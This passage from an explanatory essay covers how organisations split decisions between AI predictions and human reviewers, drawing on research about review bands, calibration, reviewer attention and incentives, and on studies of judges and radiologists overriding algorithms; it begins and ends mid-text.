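With the other two language models, three human scores came within 0.013 points of the full human benchmark. The rule beat some plausible alternatives. When people scored only two aspects, choosing those where the AI and reviewers seemed most likely to disagree gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than the rule did.

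These results probably overstate how well the method works, because a language model extracted the "human" aspect scores from the same published reviews that supplied the overall score to be predicted. Tan and colleagues partly addressed this by taking the aspect scores from one reviewer and predicting the average score of the others. Human scores for three aspects still closed 88.7% to 94.5% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and adding all ten human scores. Tan and colleagues don't claim that the method saves time, since a reviewer has to read the paper before assessing any part of it.

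When choosing three aspects, the rule picked the same ones for every paper: the rigour of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance. A conference could therefore have used a fixed list, at least with these aspects and these language models.

The rule never selected ethics and societal impact. Only 1.6% to 3.8% of the reviews discussed it, so the human score hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which factors a person must always assess. They found that always having a person assess ethics added one question per paper and made little difference to accuracy.

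The rule leaves out how harmful it would be to publish a paper because it is designed to reduce squared error, which measures only how far a predicted score is from the reviewers' score. It helps decide where people can best improve a prediction. A conference that cares about rare but serious harms has to account for their severity separately.

### Getting the numbers right

The bank's rule needs calibrated probabilities, a known reviewer error rate and known payoffs. An AI is calibrated if, for example, 4% of the payments to which it gives a 4% chance of fraud are fraudulent. If it gives a group of payments a 1% chance when the true figure is 4%, the bank approves them without review and expects to lose 1.80 on each. It loses 7.20 on average, when a perfect review would have cost 3 per payment.

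Chow's rule assumes that the true probabilities are known. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, consider the rule inappropriate when a system has only estimated them from data, and prefer to set the cut-offs using error rates measured on past cases. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as the system places each case on the correct side of each cut-off. For the bank, accuracy therefore matters most around the edges of the review band. The lower edge is harder to get right, because distinguishing a 1% chance of fraud from a 3% chance takes many past payments.

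Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, faced this problem with an AI that classifies whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which is warm enough to harm salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and that a false alarm is 3 times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a day that the AI classes as cool is then worth reviewing when there is more than a 1% chance that the AI is wrong.

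They compared Chow's rule with a more elaborate method that used six kinds of information to estimate the chance of an error. The elaborate method was slightly better at ranking days by risk, but it had only 1,195 past days from which to estimate the 1% cut-off. Its cost was 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule. So Chow's rule can work well with estimated probabilities, despite Hendrickx and colleagues' warning, if the estimates are close enough to the truth.

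Chow's rule did much worse when Yu and colleagues applied the same AI to ten other river stations. The AI was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station, but the rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days for review. A separate check for unfamiliar data flagged every day at every station. If the reviewer made no mistakes, reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. An organisation that starts using an AI on a new group of customers should therefore measure the AI's calibration again before relying on the old review band.

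People can also guard against a faulty AI by setting limits beforehand. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give the example of a petrol station manager who won't charge more than $5.00 a gallon because a nearby station charges $4.80. If the software recommends $5.10, the manager charges $5.00. They find that such limits usually add nothing when the algorithm approaches the best decision as it gets more data. Limits can help when the algorithm ignores competitors, relies on a wrong model of demand or learns from corrupted data. In these examples the manager mainly corrects a prediction, without looking at each case.

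The reviewer's error rate is often harder to measure than the AI's calibration. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only if it lets the payment through. When an analyst refuses a payment, nobody learns whether the refusal was right. The bank could approve a few refused payments at random to find out, but this is expensive. At a fraud probability of 30%, the expected loss is 54 from approving and 14 from refusing, so each test adds an expected loss of 40.

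Yu and colleagues suggest estimating reviewer accuracy from audited decisions. They also derive the rule that sending a set of cases to reviewers increases the number of correct decisions only if the reviewers are more accurate than the AI on that set. They simulated their reviewers with the same chance of error on every case. Real reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the AI, and using their average error rate would then overstate how much they help.

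### The judgement made before any review

The bank has to judge the payoffs before any case reaches a reviewer. It can't find them just by counting past cases, as it can with the other inputs.

Judging how bad each kind of error is can matter more than the review. In the river example, the AI originally classed a day as warm when the probability was above 50%, which ignores how much worse it is to miss a warm day than to raise a false alarm. This policy led to a loss of about 2.6 per day. Moving the threshold to reflect the payoffs reduced the loss to 0.596 without any human review, and adding review under Chow's rule reduced it only a little further, to 0.416. Yu and colleagues also varied the loss assigned to a missed warm day from 1 to 500. With the same predictions, the share of days that their elaborate method sent for review rose from 1.7% to 44%.

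The review band also depends on the bank's payoffs. Suppose the bank decides that refusing an honest payment costs 40 instead of 20. The decision threshold rises from 10% to 18.2%. With an analyst who errs on 10% of cases, the review band changes from 3.0%–41.7% to 4.2%–61.1%, even though the predictions are the same. The bank now automatically approves a payment with a 3.5% chance of fraud, which it would previously have sent to the analyst. It now sends the analyst a payment with a 50% chance of fraud, which it would previously have refused automatically.

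Analysts can't easily tell if the bank has set these figures wrongly. Suppose refusing an honest payment really costs 40, but the bank has entered 20. It will automatically refuse payments with a fraud probability between 41.7% and 61.1%, even though they are worth reviewing. At 50%, each refusal costs the bank 6 more than a review would have. The analysts never see these payments, so their work gives them little reason to question the figure. Tan and colleagues recommend a full human review of a random sample of cases. Analysts would then see some of the refused payments, but this would reveal the mistake only if the bank asked how the refusal affected the customer as well as whether the payment was fraudulent.

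## What happens when reviewers cannot attend to everything

People who review more cases have less attention for each one, so one drawback of reviewing a case is that the same person reviews other cases less carefully. The bank's review band omits this drawback because it treats each payment separately, as if an analyst could do any number of reviews equally well.

### Formal and real authority

Managers had this problem long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little control over what it does.

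In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at first, and each can put effort into finding out. If the boss learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite project. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because a project picked blindly could be much worse. Suppose the boss learns the payoffs 30% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time, independently. The boss makes the choice herself in 30% of cases and approves the subordinate's choice in another 56%. In the remaining 14%, neither knows enough to go ahead. The boss always has formal authority, but the subordinate has real authority in more than half of the cases.

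Approving a proposal without checking it makes sense for someone who knows less than the proposer and has similar enough aims, so it isn't necessarily lazy. Aghion and Tirole find that it becomes more common when the boss supervises more people or has to decide quickly. It also gives subordinates more reason to investigate, because they expect less interference. For this reason, the best-run firm in their model always gives its bosses slightly too much to supervise.

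An AI system doesn't need this encouragement, so when it replaces the subordinate, the main remaining reason to approve its output unchecked is to save attention for something else.

### Choosing what to watch

Agrawal and colleagues adapt the idea to AI in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. One person has formal authority over many kinds of decision, and an AI makes predictions for all of them. If the person watches a kind of decision, they can spot its hidden costs and opportunities. If they don't, the prediction alone determines the action, and the economists say the machine has real authority. The size of the hidden cost or opportunity, Δ, differs between kinds of decision. The more kinds the person watches, the less likely they are to spot a hidden cost in each one.

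Take the bank that chooses between bonds paying 8 and a loan paying 10 or 0. Suppose its AI predicts perfectly which businesses will survive, and that 20% of loans have a hidden cost. The bank makes four equally common kinds of loan, with hidden costs of 12 for construction, 10 for exports, 8 for farms and 7 for shops. By the earlier formula, spotting every hidden cost is worth 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 per decision respectively. Suppose also that the reviewer's detection rate falls as they watch more kinds:

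| Loans the reviewer watches | Hidden costs spotted | Total gain from one decision of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 90% | 0.90 |
| Construction and exports | 80% | 1.44 |
| Construction, exports and farms | 65% | 1.56 |
| All four | 50% | 1.45 |

The reviewer should ignore shop loans, because watching them would gain 0.25 on those loans but lose 0.36 on the other three kinds. An auditor who looked only at shop loans could correctly report that human review would have helped, but the bank would still be right not to review them.

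Agrawal and colleagues prove that the best plan always has a cut-off of this sort. The person watches the kinds of decision with the highest Δ and leaves the rest to the machine, including some where their judgement would have helped.

### How the cut-off moves

Better prediction can widen the range of decisions left to the machine. Agrawal and colleagues show that this happens if, at the cut-off, better prediction reduces the value of spotting opportunities by at least as much as it raises the value of spotting costs. The range can widen even when this condition fails, because better prediction also makes it more worthwhile to concentrate on the decisions the person already watches.

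For example, suppose the bank's AI identifies the state only 25% of the time, and the reviewer spots 80% of hidden opportunities however many kinds of loan they watch. Watching shop loans then gains about 0.12 and loses 0.09 elsewhere, so the reviewer should watch all four kinds. With perfect prediction, the gain rises to 0.25 but the loss rises to 0.36, so the reviewer should stop watching shop loans even though reviewing them has become more valuable.

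Under the paper's assumptions, better prediction can never narrow the machine's range, because overload harms only the reviewer's ability to spot costs, and better prediction makes that ability more valuable. The result changes if overload also harms the ability to spot opportunities. If the detection rates in the table applied to opportunities too, the reviewer should watch two kinds of loan without any prediction and three with perfect prediction.

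When high-stakes cases become more common, it can also be best for people to watch fewer kinds of case. Suppose construction loans become three times as common. With perfect prediction, the total gain from watching construction and export loans is 3.04, but it falls to 2.86 if the reviewer watches farm loans as well. The reviewer should therefore drop farm loans, even though more of the bank's lending now involves large hidden costs. The total amount of human judgement could go up or down, because the reviewer watches fewer kinds of loan but intervenes more often in those.

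In the model, attention depends on how many kinds of decision a person reviews, regardless of how many cases there are. But a reviewer with three times as many construction loans to read would probably have even less time for farm loans.

### When a better AI weakens the reason to look

In the analysis so far, the AI's accuracy has not affected how hard the reviewer tries. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a person who has to put in effort to learn the payoffs of different options. The AI may learn these payoffs too, so in this model it can supply judgement as well as prediction. The organisation decides whether the person or the AI has the final say.

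If the AI has the final say, the person's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so a more capable AI gives the person less reason to look. A person with the final say has more reason to look, but may choose what suits them. A lorry driver, for example, might take a route through a friend's town to have lunch there.

Suppose the organisation's favourite option is worth 100 to it, and the person's favourite is worth 90 to the organisation. The person gets half as much benefit from the organisation's favourite as from their own. If nobody learns the payoffs, nothing happens and the value is 0. With the paper's simplest assumption about the cost of effort, the results are:

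| How often the AI learns the payoffs | Person's success rate if the AI has the final say | Value to the organisation | Person's success rate if the person has the final say | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 50% | 50% | 72.5 | 75% | 80 |
| 80% | 20% | 83.6 | 60% | 86 |
| 95% | 5% | 95.2 | 52.5% | 92.4 |

An AI that succeeds 50% or 80% of the time leaves the organisation worse off than it would be with no AI, whether the AI or a person has the final say. If the organisation uses such an AI anyway, it should let the person decide. The AI becomes worth having at a success rate of about 89%, and by then it should have the final say.

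Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less accurate AI than it could have built. It may even prefer one biased towards options the person dislikes, since the person will then work harder to find an alternative. Neither conclusion holds, and a more accurate AI is always better, if the person's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality or if the person's aims are far enough from the organisation's.

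Their model doesn't let the organisation pay the reviewer for good results. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that using such payments to motivate people to oversee an AI can cost more as the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose checking a case takes $1 worth of effort and catches every error, and the reviewer earns a bonus whenever the final decision is right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100. The bank could pay only for errors caught, but it would need to know which overrides were right, and it rarely learns this when it refuses a payment.

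### An experiment with recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people do worse with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he could check every decision. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

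He randomly gave them no AI or one of three AI systems, which were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate theirs was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the other 32 counted. After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 decisions to analyse. Adding his estimated effects to the averages for unaided recruiters gives:

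| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence, from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

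The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the idea of falling asleep. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. If AI simply replaced effort, the recruiters with no AI should have spent the longest. Perhaps a doubtful recommendation gives people something extra to check.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment and would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time by itself, and recruiters reduced this to about 74%. He also notes that the AI descriptions differed in more than the accuracy figure. One system was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", the other as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". He doubts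 that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) also found people making poor use of good advice. Participants knew that an AI was 85% accurate, but some replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. The task offered little reward for extra effort, so making people try harder would not have solved the problem.

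Dell'Acqua told his recruiters to ignore everything except mathematical ability, so the experiment tested how people check predictions. It can't show whether a better AI makes people put less effort into assessing payoffs, which is the effort that matters in the model by Athey and colleagues. The experiment also gives an organisation little reason to buy a worse AI. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks as other ways to keep people attentive.

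### Spending a fixed budget of checks

The attention model assumes that the organisation already knows which kinds of decision most need a person, but with a new AI, it may not know where the predictions are reliable. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes an algorithm that learns where they are reliable while spending a fixed budget on human checks.

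Their main example is a survey. An AI predicts how everyone in a population would answer each question, and a company pays some of them to answer as well. To estimate the average answer to a question, the algorithm calculates

average human answer + λ × (AI's average prediction for everyone − AI's average prediction for the people asked)

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how useful the predictions are for that question. Suppose the people asked give an average answer of 3.0, and the AI predicted an average of 3.4 for them and 3.6 for everyone. The people asked seem to score slightly lower than the population as a whole, so a λ of 0.5 raises the estimate to 3.1.

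A question's difficulty, A, is the variance that remains in people's answers after subtracting λ times the AI's predictions. With n human answers, the expected squared error of the estimate is about A/n. If the company knew each A, it should buy answers in proportion to

√(importance × A / cost per answer)

A question that is four times as difficult or four times as important as another should get twice as many answers. A question that costs four times as much per answer should get half as many.

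Since the company doesn't know A, the algorithm starts by buying a few answers to every question, three in the tests. It then calculates a priority for each question:

importance × (estimated A + an allowance for uncertainty) / (cost × n²)

The algorithm collects the next answer for the question with the highest priority, updates that question's λ and A, and repeats. If two questions have ten answers each and difficulties of 4 and 1, their priorities before the allowance are 0.04 and 0.01, so the algorithm chooses the harder question next. The allowance stops it from neglecting a question that looked easy by chance.

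Ye and colleagues tested the algorithm on 68 questions from a survey of more than 2,000 people, using GPT-4.1-mini to predict each person's answers. They compared it with dividing the budget equally among the questions and making the same correction for the AI's predictions. The figures below are squared errors added up over all the questions and multiplied by 100:

| Human answers bought | Algorithm | Equal division |
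|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| 2,000 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| 3,000 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 4,000 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

The algorithm improved only slightly on equal division, needing at most 4.5% fewer answers to reach the same accuracy. With fewer than about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, it did worse. The weak results came mostly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few people all say yes, the algorithm treats the question as easy and collects few further answers while its estimate is still wrong.

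The algorithm does better when tasks differ more. In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 answers, it produced about a quarter less error than dividing the checks equally. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together in the survey data, the reduction was up to 40%. An organisation with a small budget or similar tasks may as well divide its checks equally.

The algorithm estimates averages and does not correct individual decisions. The bank could use it to divide an audit among different kinds of payment and estimate the AI's error rate for each. The bank needs these error rates to set review bands. It would still have to choose the importance weights itself.

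### Naming a reviewer for every decision

An organisation may name a reviewer for every decision as a safeguard, or because the law requires one. This gives the reviewer formal authority, but real authority depends on having the time and information to disagree. If the bank names its reviewer for all four kinds of loan and the reviewer tries to watch them all, the total gain falls from 1.56 to 1.45. If the reviewer quietly ignores shop loans, the gain stays at 1.56, but the bank's records show human review of loans that the AI decided.

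Making more people responsible for each decision may not help. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when several owners share the return from a project, each has less reason to investigate it. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, the chance that at least one of them learns the payoffs falls. Similarly, two reviewers who share responsibility for a payment could each rely on the other to check it.

The bank would do better to name someone responsible for each kind of decision and record whether anyone examines individual cases. For shop loans, that person could set the payoffs in advance and have a small random sample reviewed. The sample would help the bank tell whether a low override rate means that the AI is usually right or that nobody is checking its decisions.

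A reviewer's responsibility for mistakes should also depend on how much attention they can give. Aghion and Tirole cite a growing legal view that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, because they are then more likely to have real control. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who is given ten loans a day is more responsible for a mistake than one who is given a thousand.

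## Whether human overrides show judgement or mistaken prediction

Reviewers may override an AI because they are contributing judgement that it lacks, or because they are making worse predictions than it does. The record of an override doesn't give the reason, so a manager who sees many overrides may mistake worse predictions for judgement.

A judge must decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. An algorithm estimates a 15% risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The court's policy is to detain people only when the risk is above 20%, so the algorithm recommends release, but the judge orders detention. The judge may think the risk is 25%, or may accept the 15% estimate but believe that courts should detain anyone above 10%.

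A judge who overrides the algorithm to detain someone may disagree with its prediction or with the court's payoffs. If detention is equally harmful whether or not the person would have misbehaved, a judge with a threshold of 20% treats misconduct as five times as bad as detention, and a judge with a threshold of 10% treats it as ten times as bad. The decision to detain shows only that the judge's estimate of the risk is above the judge's own threshold, and many combinations of estimate and threshold would lead to the same decision.

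Following up the case doesn't show whether an override reflected judgement or mistaken prediction, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss court. Researchers see outcomes only for the people judges released, just as a bank learns about fraud only from the payments it lets through.

### Comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) explain how to rule out strictness as the reason a judge's results differ from an algorithm's. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. If the judge agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest and only prefers a different threshold, those 80 will be the ones the algorithm ranks as safest. If 12 of the judge's 80 misbehave, but only 10 of the algorithm's 80 would have, strictness can't explain the difference.

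Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, had earlier made a similar comparison using bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. To deal with the missing outcomes, they relied on the fact that defendants reach judges almost at random. Lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would detain, which reveals how such people behave. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. (The study counts missed court appearances as crime.)

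The judges might have been pursuing goals that the algorithm ignored. A judge who cares most about violence could sensibly release someone likely to miss a court date and detain someone less likely to miss it but more dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while reducing racial disparities. So neither preventing violence nor reducing racial disparities explains why the judges did worse, but other goals might. If judges release riskier defendants who have young children because jail would harm the family, their decisions look like bad predictions in this comparison.

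Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges' decisions, so their conclusion requires the judges to share the same payoffs and the same kinds of private information. Suppose two judges rank defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does, but one detains people above 10% and the other above 30%. Between them, they will detain some people with a 15% risk and release others with a 25% risk. An algorithm with a single threshold would do better, even though neither judge predicted badly.

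### A test that allows judges to have different payoffs

Rambachan examines each judge separately and makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. He first proves that some assumption is necessary. If a judge's payoffs can depend on everything about a defendant, any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction, because the judge might care about whatever distinguishes the defendants released from those detained.

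The researcher therefore has to specify which characteristics can affect the payoffs. One option is to let the judge's threshold vary by race, but to assume that a history of missing court matters only because it helps predict whether someone will miss court again. Among defendants of the same race, the judge should then release everyone whose risk of missing court is below a single threshold and detain everyone above it. This should hold even if the judge noticed something in court that the researcher can't see, since such information only helps the judge place people on the correct side of the threshold.

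For example, suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed court before, and 35% of them miss it again. Out of every 100 defendants of the same race with clean records, the judge detains 40 and releases 60, of whom 6 miss court. A more lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 9 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed it, at most 19 of the 100 would miss court if released. Subtracting the 6 whom the first judge released leaves at most 13 of that judge's 40 detainees, or 32.5%, who would have missed court. No single risk threshold for detention can justify both decisions, because releasing the defendants with bad records implies a threshold of at least 35%, while detaining those with clean records implies one of at most 32.5%.

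Using New York data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because a judge can predict badly and still pass the test. The mistakes involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were.

Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. Replacing them only at the two extremes never made the results worse and improved them by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case could make the results up to 25% worse, depending on how heavily missed court dates were weighed against detention. These are worst-case figures, because nobody knows exactly what the detained defendants would have done. A court might therefore do best to automate the clearest cases and leave the rest to judges, even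 those who handle the clearest cases badly.

The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published Rambachan's paper in 2024, but the decisions it covers are more than a decade old. Its finding would not hold if judges cared about a defendant's record for its own sake, for instance because they wanted to punish people who had missed court before. The record would then affect the payoffs as well as the prediction.

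There is good reason to let the threshold vary with race when analysing judges' decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to judges' decisions, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct. It finds evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race to predict behaviour. A judge who sets a lower threshold for Black defendants is applying payoffs, which counts as judgement in the economists' sense, but a court should not want that judgement. An override can therefore reflect payoffs and still be a bad decision.

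### When poor skill looks like caution

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) tested whether reviewers who raise more alarms than others are more cautious, using radiologists looking for pneumonia. The study did not involve overriding an AI, but it separates prediction from payoffs in a setting where, as with bail, only one of the two decisions reveals the outcome. Doctors often can't tell whether a patient who has taken antibiotics ever had pneumonia, but an untreated patient who has it will eventually develop clear symptoms.

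Chan and colleagues used 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random. They counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and came back with the disease within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient between the same percentiles for miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2% to 1.8%.

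The radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases. They must have differed in more than caution, because greater caution alone would have led them to miss fewer. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have pneumonia. The first diagnoses 90 people and misses 5 cases, and the second diagnoses 120 people and misses 15. The second radiologist did worse however one weighs misses against false alarms, having missed more cases and raised 75 false alarms to the first's 35.

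Chan and colleagues then estimated skill and payoffs together. On average, the radiologists acted as if a miss were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio was 5.60 at the 10th percentile and 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to decision thresholds of about 15% and 11% by the formula used for the bank. The radiologists therefore mostly agreed about payoffs and differed more in skill. The correlation between a radiologist's reading and the patient's true condition ranged from 0.76 to 0.93. Skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

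Lack of skill can lead to more diagnoses. Because missed diagnoses are so harmful, a radiologist who reads scans poorly gets better results by treating more doubtful cases. A hospital that saw this as excessive caution and told all its radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could make things worse. Improving their accuracy would do more good.

*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, a much smaller study of salivary gland ultrasound scans, found a similar pattern. Of its six examiners, the two who were worst at distinguishing malignant from benign growths were also the most inclined to call a growth malignant. Six people are too few to establish that one caused the other.

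Chan and colleagues' model assumes that each radiologist weighs the two errors in the same way for every patient. A radiologist who treated frail patients at a lower probability of pneumonia, because the disease is more dangerous for them, would appear less skilled. The results would also be misleading if the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often had received sicker patients. Chan and colleagues found only small differences between the radiologists' patients, and their main results held at hospitals where these differences were negligible.

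### Whether people who override more do better

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm's advice made worse hires overall. If managers usually rejected the advice because they knew something about an applicant that the algorithm didn't, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

That finding counts against the managers only if the researchers and the firms agree on what makes a good hire. A manager who picks people for their patience with difficult customers might do badly if recruits are judged by, for example, how long they stay in the job. A minority of managers may also have made sound exceptions that don't show up in the average.

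Evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others (2021), who found that differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. But they also cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

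Bail judges are easier to assess because the law limits the goals they may pursue. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. A simple points system gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

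Angelova and colleagues estimated what the detained defendants would have done if released by comparing how many people each judge released with how many of those people misbehaved. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who released everyone, and repeated this for defendants below each risk score.

Across 37,855 cases, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same share of defendants to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The second estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

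The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% misbehaved. If they had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have misbehaved. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, so the people the judges detained were on average safer than the people they released. The 9% is rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would have slightly increased total misconduct, because more people would have been free to commit it.

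The judges may still have weighed outcomes differently from the law. When Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. They also made the comparison separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A judge who favoured young defendants, for example, should still have chosen well among defendants of the same age. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

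A goal that these groups don't capture, such as keeping people in their jobs, could still explain some of the apparent mistakes. The judges also had little chance to get information the algorithm lacked. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and generally lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers who can question a defendant or phone a customer may do better than these judges.

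### What the better judges did differently

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not have found them by counting overrides. Both groups overrode it for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court could not have identified the better judges by their years of experience either, although former police officers were less likely to be among them.

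To test whether the better judges had useful private information, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The model represents a judge who uses only those facts and treats similar defendants alike. Defendants' misconduct rates were lower under the better judges' decisions than under their model's, which suggests that these judges knew something else that helped. The rates were higher under the weaker judges' decisions than under their model's, so whatever else those judges considered made their decisions worse.

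The written reports contain some clues about what this was. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither strongly predicted risk. They gave too little weight to official warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a note that the defendant threatened others. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

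In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

Better prediction may explain only part of the better judges' success. Among defendants with the same risk score, these judges were 9.3 percentage points more likely to impose conditions about drugs or alcohol and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If treatment or supervision prevented misconduct, part of their success came from choosing a better action for the defendant. The main analysis can't detect this because it treats every decision as either release or detention.

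Angelova and colleagues' paper appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result, but the points system they studied dates from 2016. Better algorithms are harder for people to improve on. When Angelova and colleagues instead compared judges with a machine-learning model like the one from the New York study, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

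### Finding cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart

An organisation can also test for private information directly, by checking whether experts can distinguish cases that look the same to an algorithm. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can reliably say which of them is ill, the doctor must know something that isn't in the X-ray. Identical X-rays are rare, so *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses a looser definition of looking the same.

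They start with a set of algorithms that an organisation might use, and divide the cases into groups within which none of those algorithms is much help. In each group S, every algorithm f has to satisfy

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Here X is the data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance is close to zero if cases with higher predictions are no more likely to have the outcome. The next step is to calculate the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcome in the same group. If this covariance is clearly different from zero, the expert is adding information, and a simple formula fitted to that group can turn the expert's answer into a better prediction.

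Alur and colleagues prove that this reduces the average squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's predictions and the outcomes, minus 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor diagnoses the illness in 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the error falls by at least 0.09 if α is zero. An algorithm that can only give everyone in the group a 50% chance of being ill has an error of 0.25, and using the doctor's diagnoses lowers that to 0.16.

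They tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition to detect a collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But there was a group of 148 patients, or 29.6% of the total, whom all eight algorithms classed as ill. Converting the published percentages into numbers of patients gives:

| | Healthy patients correctly cleared, out of 42 | Ill patients missed, out of 106 |
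|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight algorithms | 0 | 0 |
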